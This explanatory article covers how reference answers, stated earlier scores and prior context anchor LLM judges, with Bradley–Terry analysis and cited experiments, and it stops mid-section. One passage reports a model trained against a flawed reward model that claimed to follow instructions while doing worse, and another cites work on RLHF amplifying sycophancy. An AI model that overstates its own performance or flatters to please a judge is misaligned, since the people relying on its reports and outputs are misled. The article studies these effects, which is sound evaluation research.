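# How reference answers, stated scores and earlier context anchor LLM judges

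## What LLM judges do and what an anchor is

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess text, usually text written by another language model. Developers use LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because many tasks, such as writing a letter or explaining an idea, have no single right answer that an ordinary program could check. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported an early systematic test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on models' answers to 80 two-part questions. Leaving ties aside, verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4 matched the human ones 85% of the time, compared with 81% between two humans.

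Figures like these are based on the assumption that the verdict reflects the responses. But a judge's prompt often contains other material, such as a reference answer, a score from an earlier round, or the conversation so far. An anchor is any such material that shifts the judgment. The task, the rubric and the responses do not count as anchors, however strongly they affect the result.

### The judge's prompt

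A judge receives a task, a rubric (the criteria for a good response), one or two responses and sometimes a reference answer. A minimal prompt, made up for illustration, might run:

```
Score the response from 0 to 5. A good response is correct and
explains the method so that a pupil could follow it.

Task: A shirt costs 40 euros after a 20% discount. What did it
cost before?

Response: 50 euros. The sale price is 80% of the old price, and
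40 / 0.8 = 50.

Return a score and one sentence of explanation.
```

This shirt prompt is an example of pointwise judging, in which the judge scores or classifies one response at a time. In pairwise judging, the judge compares two responses and picks the better one. A pairwise version would add a Response B, perhaps "48 euros, because 20% of 40 is 8", and ask for A, B or a tie.

Prompts used in practice follow the same plan with more detail. The pointwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) lists four criteria (helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness) and requires a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 with a verbal label for each band, from "unacceptable" to "excellent", and has the judge return a score, an accept-or-reject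 flag and a rationale. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the judge always gets the task first, then a reference solution, then the candidate's solution.

The two formats suit different jobs. Pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while pointwise judging matters where someone needs an absolute mark, as in grading students' work. Each has a weakness that Zheng and colleagues pointed out early. A pointwise judge may miss a subtle difference between two responses, and its scores may drift if the judge model changes. Pairwise judging gets expensive, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models: for 22 models and 750 questions, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, needed 173,250 comparisons from each judge. (To avoid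 that cost, benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare every model with one fixed opponent, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues also call an "anchor", in a sense unrelated to the one used here.)

Comparing two pointwise scores gives a pairwise preference. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does this to evaluate both kinds of judge with the same measure. The reverse doesn't work, because A can beat B even if neither is good. Most experiments on anchors use pointwise judges, and their results may not carry over to choices between two responses.

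### Where the verdicts go

Many verdicts end up in benchmark rankings, where a model's place depends on its average score or on how often it wins.

Other judges work as acceptance gates, where a program uses the judge's score to accept an output or send it back. Kapetanovic and colleagues set the threshold at 4.0 out of 5. In *BenGER*, a solution needs 4 grade points out of 18 to pass, which corresponds to 50 raw points out of 100. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pointwise judge that gates each step of a process while it is running. Near the threshold, a small shift in score can change the outcome. With a threshold of 4.0, an output that scores 4.1 is accepted, while one that scores 3.9 goes back for revision. The revised version may then reach the judge with the old score still attached, which is one common way for an anchor to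 get into a prompt.

The third use is training. A reward model gives a response a numerical score, and developers use it to train a language model toward responses that score well. Building one takes many preference labels, each recording which of two responses is better. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) traces how LLM judges took over part of this labelling. In Constitutional AI, a model compares two samples under a written list of principles, and its preferences replace human labels for harmlessness. Later work took the preferences from an off-the-shelf model and got results similar to those from human feedback on summarization and dialogue. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained their reward models on 26 million preference pairs, which they selected from 40 million with a mix of human annotators, LLM judges and automatic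 filtering.

Errors in the judge can matter more in training than on a leaderboard, because the trained model learns to do whatever the judge rewards. For example, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tested several pairwise, rubric-based reward models. Training with the most accurate one produced a language model that claimed to follow instructions but did worse on an instruction-following test than the model it started from.

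### The Bradley–Terry model

Both rankings and reward models need a way to get from many separate verdicts to one score per item. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the quality scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, each response wins half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, A wins about 88% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable.

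Ernst Zermelo described the model in 1928 for chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the assumptions from which one can derive it, and two of these bear on anchors. The first is that comparisons are independent once the items' strengths are fixed, so an earlier verdict has no influence on the next one. The second is Luce's choice axiom for choices from larger sets, which implies that the odds between two items stay the same whatever else is on offer.

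The model assumes that context has no effect. Each response has one fixed quality score, the difference between the two scores determines the odds, and the formula has no term for a reference answer, a previous rating or the preceding case. People's choices violate this assumption even without an anchor. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) starts from the observation that the pair being compared can itself distort the choice, even producing cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

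LLM judges are known to favour a response for its position in the prompt, which the ordinary model does not account for. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) therefore adds a term for a constant preference for whichever response comes first, plus terms for features such as length. When all these terms are zero, the result is the ordinary model. Leaving out a term that belongs in the model can make a judge appear much less sensitive to quality than it is. In a calculation in *OSCAR* (2026), a judge has a true sensitivity of 1 to quality differences but also favours one position. When the position effect reaches 4, a model without a position term estimates the sensitivity at 0.08.

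An experimenter can test the effect of position by swapping the order of the responses. A reference or an earlier score that appears in every prompt doesn't vary, so the fitted scores would absorb its influence. Detecting that influence requires running the same judgment with and without the anchor.

### Anchoring in people

The term "anchor" comes from psychology. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

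People can anchor on a number they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman also gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 through 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw the numbers in descending order (8 × 7 × 6 and so on) and 512 for those who saw them in ascending order. The students had apparently anchored on the first few steps of their own calculation. For an LLM judge, the equivalent anchor would be its own score from an earlier round.

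Rating a response differs from guessing a fact about the United Nations, and experiments on ratings give less uniform results. *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings* (Oezcelik and Tolksdorf, 2023) reports an online slider experiment with 246 people, most of whom rated a product's quality over twelve rounds. They saw a range certain to contain the true quality and earned more the closer their rating was to it, so the best choice was always the middle of the range. Some saw no suggested rating, while others saw one at the top of the scale, at the bottom, or at the average their group of five had given in the previous round. The suggestions gave no information about the true quality because each round used a new range.

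Compared with no suggestion, the high suggestion raised ratings by about 3% of the range, and the group average raised them by about 4%. The low suggestion did not lower ratings. They rose slightly, and the authors suggest people may have over-corrected, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants also considered the group average more relevant than the fixed suggestions, though it was no more useful. The effect may therefore have depended partly on where people thought the number came from.

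Researchers still disagree about why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf list three rival explanations, including that the anchor prompts people to search for evidence in its favour and that it distorts how they use the response scale. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* rejects Tversky and Kahneman's account. A language model that shifts its score toward a number in its prompt behaves as people do in anchoring experiments, though not necessarily for the same reason.

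### Three families of anchor

The anchors that researchers have put before LLM judges fall into three families.

A reference answer is an answer that the judge receives as a standard for comparison. In the shirt prompt, it could be "50 euros". It could also be wrong ("48 euros") or come with a quality label, such as "this answer would earn 3 out of 5".

A stated score or verdict is a rating, label or preference that the prompt presents as someone's earlier judgment, such as "previous score: 2" or "most users preferred Response B". Kapetanovic and colleagues note that, outside experiments, it may be a tag on a revised draft, a label from an earlier pipeline stage, or the result of a model's previous round of self-evaluation.

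Preceding context covers earlier turns of a conversation, items the judge has already scored, past cases and discussion by other agents. Designers often have good reasons to include it. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 had trouble locating an assistant's earlier reply when they split a two-turn conversation over two prompts, so they showed the whole conversation in one prompt. Liu and colleagues retrieved similar pairs with human labels and put them in the prompt as examples, to bring the judge closer to human preferences. Preceding context overlaps a little with stated scores, since a past case usually comes with its score. A rating counts as a stated score only if it is for the response being judged, and as preceding context otherwise.

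Assimilation is a shift in judgment toward the anchor, as when a previous score of 2 lowers a response's score from 4 to 3.5. Contrast is a shift away from the anchor, as when a decent explanation of the shirt problem gets a lower mark because it follows five excellent ones. Both terms apply whether the anchor changes the judge's interpretation of the response or only its verdict.

A correct reference is meant to move the judge, so a change in judgement is not in itself an error. Zheng and colleagues added references because GPT-4 went along with wrong answers to maths problems that it could solve when asked separately. On their small test, its failures fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. Human raters can also be selective about what moves them. In a survey experiment by Lutz Bornmann, Christian Ganser and Alexander Tekles, summarised in LMU Munich's *Anchoring effects in the assessment of papers*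 (2023), researchers' ratings of papers shifted with citation information but not with random numbers. Whether citations ought to count is debatable, but unlike random numbers they provide some evidence about a paper.

Earlier scores are a harder case. A rater whose own impressions are noisy can sensibly give some weight to a competent colleague's rating, and Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that such anchors can help human raters calibrate. In their experiment, they drew the earlier scores at random, so the scores carried no information about the response, but they did not tell the judge this. A judge that changes its score under those conditions is not judging independently. Whether it is also judging badly depends on whether it had reason to rely on the earlier score and whether the people using its verdict wanted an independent second opinion.

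## How an anchor can change a choice between two responses

Suppose a judge prefers Response A, but switches to Response B when someone adds the line "most users preferred Response B" to the prompt. The new verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge found a mistake in A that it had missed before, or whether it followed the users' preference and would have done so whatever A contained.

If the anchor changes how good the judge takes each response to be, and the verdict follows from that, the effect runs through assessment. If the anchor moves the verdict whatever the responses contain, the effect bypasses assessment. A small addition to the Bradley–Terry formula keeps the two apart. It is a device made up for this purpose, and the numbers in the examples are invented too:

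log-odds of preferring A = [u(A|c) − u(B|c)] + g(c)

The log-odds are the logarithm of P/(1 − P), where P is the chance that A wins. The function σ converts them back into P. The letter c stands for the context, which is everything in the prompt besides the task, the rubric and the two responses. The term u(A|c) is the quality the judge assigns to A given that context. The term g(c) is a push that does not depend on what either response contains. It favors A if positive and B if negative. With no anchor and no other push, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

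Reference answers and stated verdicts could each act through either u or g. A stated verdict might lead the judge to look for faults in A, which would change u. A reference might also make the judge more sensitive to differences without counting against either response. If it widened A's lead from 0.4 to 0.8, A's share of wins would rise from 60% to 69%, entirely because the judge's assessment changed.

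### Why one pair is not enough

If a judge rates A 0.4 higher than B, A wins 60% of the time with no anchor. A stated verdict in favour of B that adds −0.8 to g lowers the log-odds to −0.4, so A wins 40% of the time. If the anchor is instead a reference answer that exposes a weak step in A and lowers u(A|c) by 0.8, the log-odds and win rate change by the same amount. Even thousands of verdicts on this pair therefore wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two effects.

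In a second example pair, the gap is 2.0, so A wins 88% of the time. Both responses match the reference equally well, so showing the judge the reference leaves A's win rate unchanged. The stated verdict again reduces the gap by 0.8, which lowers A's win rate to 77%.

The same push lowers A's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points on the close pair and 11 on the clearer one. At a gap of 5.0, the drop would be less than one point. Because a constant push changes percentages less when one response is plainly better, an experimenter who looks only at percentages may mistake the smaller effect for evidence that the judge is weighing the responses after all. Comparing log-odds avoids this mistake, although they are hard to estimate when one response wins nearly every time.

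### When a shift cancels

The formula depends only on the difference between u(A|c) and u(B|c), so an anchor that lowers both values by the same amount does not change the judge's choice between the two responses.

The same holds when someone scores two responses separately and compares the scores, but the scores may also have other uses. Suppose the responses get 4.2 and 3.9, and an anchor lowers both by 0.4, to 3.8 and 3.5. The order stays the same, but if the acceptance threshold is 4.0, the better response no longer passes. If the anchor lowers only the better response's score, the scores are 3.8 and 3.9, and the order reverses.

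That last case can easily happen by accident, for instance when a judge compares a new response with a revised draft that still carries its old score.

When responses are accepted or rejected at a threshold, the effect of a score shift also depends on how many responses score just above that threshold. In the pointwise experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, adding an earlier score and a note about the revision lowered the average score by 0.25 with Llama-3.2-3B as judge and by 0.23 with Qwen2.5-7B, both small open models. The share of accepted responses fell by 3 percentage points with Llama and by 9 with Qwen.

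Cancellation also assumes that the scale can register small differences, and many scales can't. If a judge gives whole numbers, underlying scores of 4.6 and 4.3 come out as 5 and 4. If an anchor lowers both by 0.4, they both come out as 4, and the preference becomes a tie. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) found in *The Format is the Filter* that even on a scale from 0 to 100, their three judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values and put between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores on multiples of five. With an accept-or-reject verdict, responses tied for the top score on 77–78% of the tasks. A program that picks the best response has to break such ties at random.

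### When Bradley–Terry fails

An anchor can change a judge's choices while leaving them consistent with the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose every comparison comes with the same reference answer, and the reference changes the quality the judge sees in responses A, B and C from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 1.5 and 0. The judge now favors B over A, but the model still fits perfectly with the new scores.

An anchor that shifts the choice without changing how the judge assesses the responses can go undetected in the same way. If every prompt endorses response B, the fitted model simply gives B a higher score.

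Fixed scores may not reproduce a judge's preferences when the context varies between comparisons. Hamilton and colleagues trace one derivation of the model to a condition that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1955. For any three items A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C must equal the log-odds of A over C. If their scores are 2, 1 and 0, the log-odds are 1, 1 and 2, and the condition holds. If a stated verdict lowers the log-odds of A over B by 0.8 and the other two prompts contain no verdict, the log-odds become 0.2, 1 and 2. Since 0.2 + 1 isn't 2, no set of fixed scores can reproduce them.

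One might hope that varied anchors would cancel out if there were enough of them. Let the anchor push by +3 or −3 at random in every comparison, so that the average push is zero, and pool all the labels:

| Gap without anchor | Wins with push +3 | Wins with push −3 | Pooled wins | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A over B) | 98.2% | 11.9% | 55.1% | 0.20 |
| 1 (B over C) | 98.2% | 11.9% | 55.1% | 0.20 |
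| 2 (A over C) | 99.3% | 26.9% | 63.1% | 0.54 |

The two gaps of 0.20 add up to about 0.4, well short of 0.54. The pushes cancel in the log-odds but not in the pooled labels, because pooling averages probabilities and the logistic curve is flat at its ends. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these three comparisons would put neighbouring responses about 0.25 apart, when the true distance is 1.

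The effect of pooling depends heavily on the size of the push. With ±0.8 instead of ±3, the pooled log-odds are 0.87, 0.87 and 1.78, and the sum of the first two, 1.73, is too close to 1.78 for most datasets to distinguish them. Pooling is also harmless in this respect if the contexts differ in wording but have the same effect on u and g.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general theory of hidden context, meaning any information that affects the labels but that the reward model never receives. Their examples come from human labelling and include who the annotator was and whether the instructions asked for helpful or harmless responses. An anchor in a judge's prompt also fits the definition if the resulting dataset records only the responses and the verdict. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly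 at random, a Bradley–Terry model fit to such pooled labels ranks items by Borda count, which is each item's average chance of beating the others.

In the ±3 example, the Borda ranking is still A, B, C, although the pooled labels distort the distances between the responses. The order is preserved because the pushes happened to fall evenly on all three responses. For the pair with a gap of 0.4, if half the prompts contain a push of −3 toward the weaker response and the other half contain no push, A wins 60% of the unanchored comparisons and 7% of the anchored ones, or 33% overall. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to score the worse response higher.

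*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a counterexample using preferences over two groups of responses that no Bradley–Terry model could generate. A weighted measure of the log-odds between the groups favours one of them, at 0.316, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives that group the lower average. So when the model is wrong, a fitted difference may not even have the same direction as the labels. The construction shows that this can happen, but how often judges' labels follow this pattern is an empirical question.

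Recording the context solves much of the problem. If the table also showed which way each anchor pushed the label, a model with one extra term for the push would recover the gaps of 1, 1 and 2.

### Tests that separate the routes

Before asking how an anchor changes a judge's choice, an experimenter has to know that the anchor affected the judge and not the response. Guerra, Qu and Hu faced this problem in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), which studied groups of language models that discuss a question. A model answered, read six responses attributed to other people, and answered again. If the new answer gets a lower rating, the answer may be worse, or the judge may have reacted to the discussion. The researchers therefore had each judge rate the same revised answer twice on a scale from 1 to 5, once with the discussion in the prompt and once without. Because the answer was the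 same both times, any systematic difference between the ratings must come from the judge.

The effect could still come by either route. Guerra and colleagues analysed these pointwise ratings with an equation that resembles the one above. One term represents the quality of the answer, adjusted for how strict and how discerning each judge is, and a separate term is added when the discussion is visible. But the equation assumes that the discussion's effect is separate from quality, so a good fit wouldn't show that the effect bypassed assessment. They also warn that their estimate measures a reaction to the discussion, not agreement with it, because the equation doesn't record whether the answer matches what the others said.

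Varying the quality gap between the responses is more informative, as the two pairs above illustrate. If an anchor changes the choice without changing how the judge assesses the responses, it should shift the log-odds by a similar amount whether the pair is close or has a clear winner, and even when the anchor has no bearing on the difference between the responses. An anchor that works by changing the assessment should have an effect that depends on what the responses contain.

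Gondara and colleagues tested the extreme case, a gap of exactly zero, by putting the same response in both positions, so any verdict other than a tie had to reflect position. Over 4,000 such comparisons per judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned a tie 95.8% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 99.6%. Nemotron-3-Nano did so only 42.3% of the time and leaned heavily toward the response in the first position. Adding "most users preferred Response B" to a comparison like this would give a fairly pure measure of g, because any effect of the line on how the judge rates the text would apply to both copies. A null result would be weaker evidence, because a judge that detects identical texts may call a tie despite the stated preference but follow that preference when the texts differ.

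An experimenter can also vary the anchor's value, for instance by stating that 55%, 75% or 95% of users preferred B, or that the previous score was 1, 2 or 3. If the verdict changes with the value in the same way on every pair, regardless of the responses, that is evidence for g. If the verdict shifts when any value is given but barely changes with the number, the cause may be the presence of an earlier judgment or the text around it. Neither pattern is conclusive alone, because a judge could read "previous score: 2" as a hint to be strict and then actually assess the response more strictly.

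Adding an irrelevant number tests whether the judge treats the anchor as evidence about the response. The prompt keeps its layout, but "previous score: 2" becomes, for example, "ticket number: 2". If the judgment shifts just as much, the judge can't have been using the number as evidence. Kapetanovic and colleagues say their experiment lacks such a control. Their anchored prompt contained an attempt number as well as a score, so they could measure the effect of the whole block but not of the score alone. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also affect the result. When Yagubyan (2026) tried this with two pairwise judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the response that won most often changed in 5 of 20 cases.

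Reversing the anchor means endorsing A where the original prompt endorsed B. In the example with a gap of 0.4, the log-odds are −0.4 when the anchor favours B and 1.2 when it favours A. Half their sum is 0.4, which is the preference without the anchor, and half their difference is 0.8, which is how far the anchor shifts the log-odds in either direction.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for position in *BayesJudge*. In their model, a judge's log-odds are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when B does, where θ is the preference between the responses and β is the bias toward the first position. The sum of the two log-odds divided by 4 is θ, and their difference divided by 4 is β. With only one order, no amount of data can separate θ from β. The proof assumes that position is the judge's only bias and that its strength is the same everywhere. Judges usually return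 a verdict rather than a probability, so the estimate requires many swapped pairs.

Gondara and colleagues applied the same logic to 500 pairs per judge, on a scale from −2 (strong win for the second response) to +2 (strong win for the first). They found a position bias of −0.33 for DeepSeek and Qwen and +0.89 for Nemotron. An experiment that always endorses the second response would mix the effect of the endorsement with a position bias whose direction depends on the judge. Endorsing each response in each position avoids this.

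However, a clean reversal doesn't rule out an effect on the judge's assessment. If an endorsement makes the judge see extra merit in whichever response it names, that effect also reverses. A lopsided result would suggest assessment, with a verdict against A lowering the judge's opinion of A because A has a flaw to find, and a verdict against B having little effect because B has none. Reversal therefore works best when tested across a range of quality gaps.

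### Why the baseline needs repeated runs

All these tests compare a judge's verdicts with and without an anchor, but a judge's verdict can also change when the prompt stays the same. If response A wins 60% of the time without an anchor, two runs of the identical prompt will disagree 48% of the time. If an anchor cuts A's chance of winning to 40%, a run with the anchor and a run without it will disagree 52% of the time. A. 20-point drop in A's win rate therefore raises the share of changed verdicts by only 4 points. Without the 48% baseline, an anchor that had no effect would seem to have changed almost half the verdicts.

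Yagubyan measured this instability by having two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each judge 29 pairs of responses 50 times. The flip rate of a pair is the share of its 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but for each judge, 8 of the 29 pairs had a rate above 20%. About half of all pairs were nearly steady, with an average of 2.9%. The highest rate was 56%, which can exceed 50% because a tie counts as a third outcome.

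Yagubyan underestimates how often a verdict would change on a second run by taking the average flip rate to mean about one in seven. The flip rate counts departures from the majority verdict, and either of the two runs can depart from it. At a flip rate of 20% with no ties, for example, two runs disagree 32% of the time.

Other features of the study push the figure up. Yagubyan chose pairs that were close in quality. The judges' average scores for the two sets of responses were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the responses also varied at random between runs, so the flip rate includes position bias. A judge that always picked the first response would have a flip rate of about 50%, even with no randomness in how it judged.

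Some of the variation comes from the random sampling that language models normally use to choose words. Turning it off by setting the "temperature" to zero reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports a larger test at temperature zero, with ten repeats for each of four judges. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its pairwise verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10% across the pairwise benchmarks. An apparent 5% change from an anchor would be far above the noise for Haiku but indistinguishable from it for Gemini, so the baseline has to come from the same judge on the same pairs.

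An experiment also has to record how often the judge picks each response. Yagubyan found that a majority vote over 11 runs matches the vote over all 50 with 95% probability, on average, which may be enough to decide which response won. But an anchor can cut response A's share of the verdicts from 95% to 60% without changing the majority. Detecting a change from 60% to 40% on a single pair, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, takes just under 100 runs in each condition. Experimenters more often spread their runs over many pairs, which needs fewer runs and estimates the average effect well. In Ayyagari's test, Gemini's verdicts on individual pairs varied, but its lists of top models were identical in all ten runs.

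*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses a related baseline for judges that classify one passage at a time as neutral or as biased in one of two directions. It compares each judge's decision on an altered passage with the same judge's decision on the original, so that a judge with unusual standards doesn't appear unstable. It also sorts the changes by type, such as neutral to biased or biased to neutral. Both methods suit anchor experiments, where changes toward the anchor and away from it mean different things. But if the baseline is a single decision per passage, ordinary run-to-run variation still counts as an effect.

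A consistent judge can still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested judges at temperature zero and found that Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the largest position bias of the 21 judges examined: the first response's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from an even split, even though each pair appeared in both orders. A judge that always followed the stated verdict would be just as consistent, so repeating the anchored prompt can't reveal the anchor's effect. Detecting that effect also requires repeats without the anchor.

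## Experiments with correct and scored reference answers

Zheng and colleagues proposed reference answers as a remedy for GPT-4's mistakes in judging simple maths. In one example, a man buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. When asked to solve the problem, GPT-4 found the correct total of $280. When asked to judge two responses, $115 and $295, it said the second was correct and justified this by adding 100, 90 and 90 to get 295.

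Their pairwise test used ten maths questions, with two models' responses shown in both orders. Giving GPT-4 a reference answer cut its failures from 14 to 3 out of 20. Telling it to solve the problem before grading left 6 failures. The responses were already in that prompt, and GPT-4 often copied their mistakes into its own solution.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write the references itself by solving each problem in a separate prompt, without the responses. They then pasted its solution into the judging prompt and told it to begin by comparing both responses with that solution. The reference therefore gave the judge an answer that the responses had not influenced, but no new knowledge. Twenty comparisons are too few to show that this works better than having the judge solve the problem first within the judging prompt. *No Free Labels* (2025) points out that the references were unfiltered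 model output, so they were not guaranteed to be right.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Guerra and colleagues ran a much larger experiment to test whether pointwise judges' ratings measured correctness at all. They used 1,500 questions from three benchmarks and four open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as judges. For each question, every judge rated the benchmark's correct answer and one of its wrong answers, both with and without the correct answer in the prompt as a reference.

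| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of correct answers (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Mean rating of wrong answers (1 to 5) | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap | 1.59 | 3.30 |
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

The gap more than doubled with the reference, but the comparison overstates how much the reference helped. The correct response was the same text as the reference, so the judge only had to match the two. The rubric also changed, from rating the response's truthfulness to rating its consistency with the reference.

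The wrong answers are a fairer test because a judge can't score them by recognizing a copy of the reference answer. Their mean rating fell by 0.72 points when the judge had the correct answer. These small judges had apparently been overrating wrong answers, although the new rubric may account for some of the drop.

Reference answers also helped judges in other languages. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists a study that trained judges for six languages. Depending on the language, the best judge reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.69 to 0.75 with reference answers and 0.63 to 0.68 without them. When the references were in the same language as the task, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.73, so the benefit depended on more than having the right answer available.

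### References written to deserve a given score

The references so far were all supposed to be correct answers, but a reference can also be a graded example that shows what a 2 or a 4 looks like. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested such references at Ant Group in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had built a judge for a financial advice assistant, and when they added one example of a 4-point response to its prompt, its scores for unrelated responses shifted.

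Their experiment was pointwise. The prompt contains an instruction, a response, a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5, and optionally a reference answer. The judge writes feedback and then gives a whole-number score. If there is a reference, the prompt states its score twice, in the task description and in the heading above the reference.

The responses came from two benchmarks with human scores, BiGGen Bench (2,780 responses) and FLASK (2,001). Both supply a full-mark reference for each instruction. To get references for the lower scores, Li and colleagues had one model write an answer to fit the rubric's description of a 1, 2, 3 or 4, and had a second model check the fit. They repeated this until the second model accepted the answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 took turns in the two roles.

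Five models then judged every response at temperature zero. The baseline prompt had no reference. The flip rate here is the share of responses whose score differs from the baseline score, so it compares two prompts, whereas Yagubyan's flip rate compares repeats of one prompt. The mean absolute deviation is the average size of the change in points, counting unchanged scores as zero. Adding a full-mark reference had these effects:

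| Judge | Flip rate, BiGGen | Mean deviation, BiGGen | Flip rate, FLASK | Mean deviation, FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 0.56 | 45.6% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.0% | 0.49 | 45.1% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6% | 0.77 | 44.6% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 0.44 | 40.5% | 0.57 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 35.4% | 0.41 | 48.6% | 0.62 |

Dividing the deviation by the flip rate gives the average change among the scores that changed. For GPT-4o this is 1.2 points on BiGGen Bench and 1.6 on FLASK, which means many of those scores moved by more than one point. The flip rates include any variation that remains between runs at temperature zero, but this is unlikely to explain most of the flips, since reordering the rubric or relabelling the scores changed only 16% to 25% of GPT-4o's scores on the same responses.

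### Why a changed score can be a better one

Neither measure shows whether the new scores are better. Suppose human raters give four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5, while a judge without a reference gives them 4, 4, 4 and 5. With a reference, the judge detects errors it had missed and gives 2, 3, 4 and 5. The flip rate is 50% and the mean deviation is 0.75, even though both changed scores now match the human ratings.

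Li and colleagues therefore also compared the judges' scores with human scores, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the judge ranks the responses exactly as people do. On both benchmarks, full-mark references gave correlations at or near the highest, above those for the baseline and for references with lower scores. Without a reference, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.57 on BiGGen Bench and 0.55 on FLASK. With a full-mark reference and the majority score from three runs, it was 0.60 and 0.63. Using the majority score may have contributed a little to the gain. Still, the full-mark prompt changed almost half of GPT-4o's scores and brought them closer to human judgment overall.

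References with scores from 1 to 4 had a different effect. DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give responses a score close to the reference's own. This assimilation is hard to defend as better grading, because the responses were the same in every condition, and adding an example of a 2 to the prompt doesn't increase the number of responses that deserve a 2.

Even so, references generally improved DeepSeek-V3's correlation with human scores. The two findings are compatible because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Without a reference, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the responses a 5, so those responses were tied. If a reference with a score of 3 turns four scores of 5 into 4, 3, 3 and 2, the ranking may improve while all four scores become too low. A leaderboard would benefit from the better ranking, but an acceptance gate with a threshold of 4 could reject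 responses that should pass.

The experiment can't show whether the reference's text or its stated score influenced the judge, because Li and colleagues always changed the two together. When the reference deserved a 2, the judge may have copied that number, or it may have compared the response with a poor answer, found them similar in some respects, and graded accordingly. Giving the judge the same reference text with different scores would help separate these explanations. Li and colleagues recommend using a full-mark reference whenever a pointwise prompt includes a reference.

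### References in pairwise judging

A reference that pulls pointwise scores may not affect pairwise judgments, because the pull cancels out if it shifts both responses equally. A reference helps in pairwise judging if it makes the difference between the responses clearer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, using tasks such as following instructions and writing summaries, where no program can check the result.

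The experiments used 1,385 response pairs from five datasets, each pair with a human verdict. The judges were eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the judges, wrote the reference answers. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response as the human annotators, averaged over both orders of the responses.

The simplest reference prompt, LLMBar-Ref, contains some general rules for judging and a reference from "a strong AI assistant", but no instructions for using the reference. HREF-Ref gives slightly more guidance, mentioning the reference under three of its five criteria.

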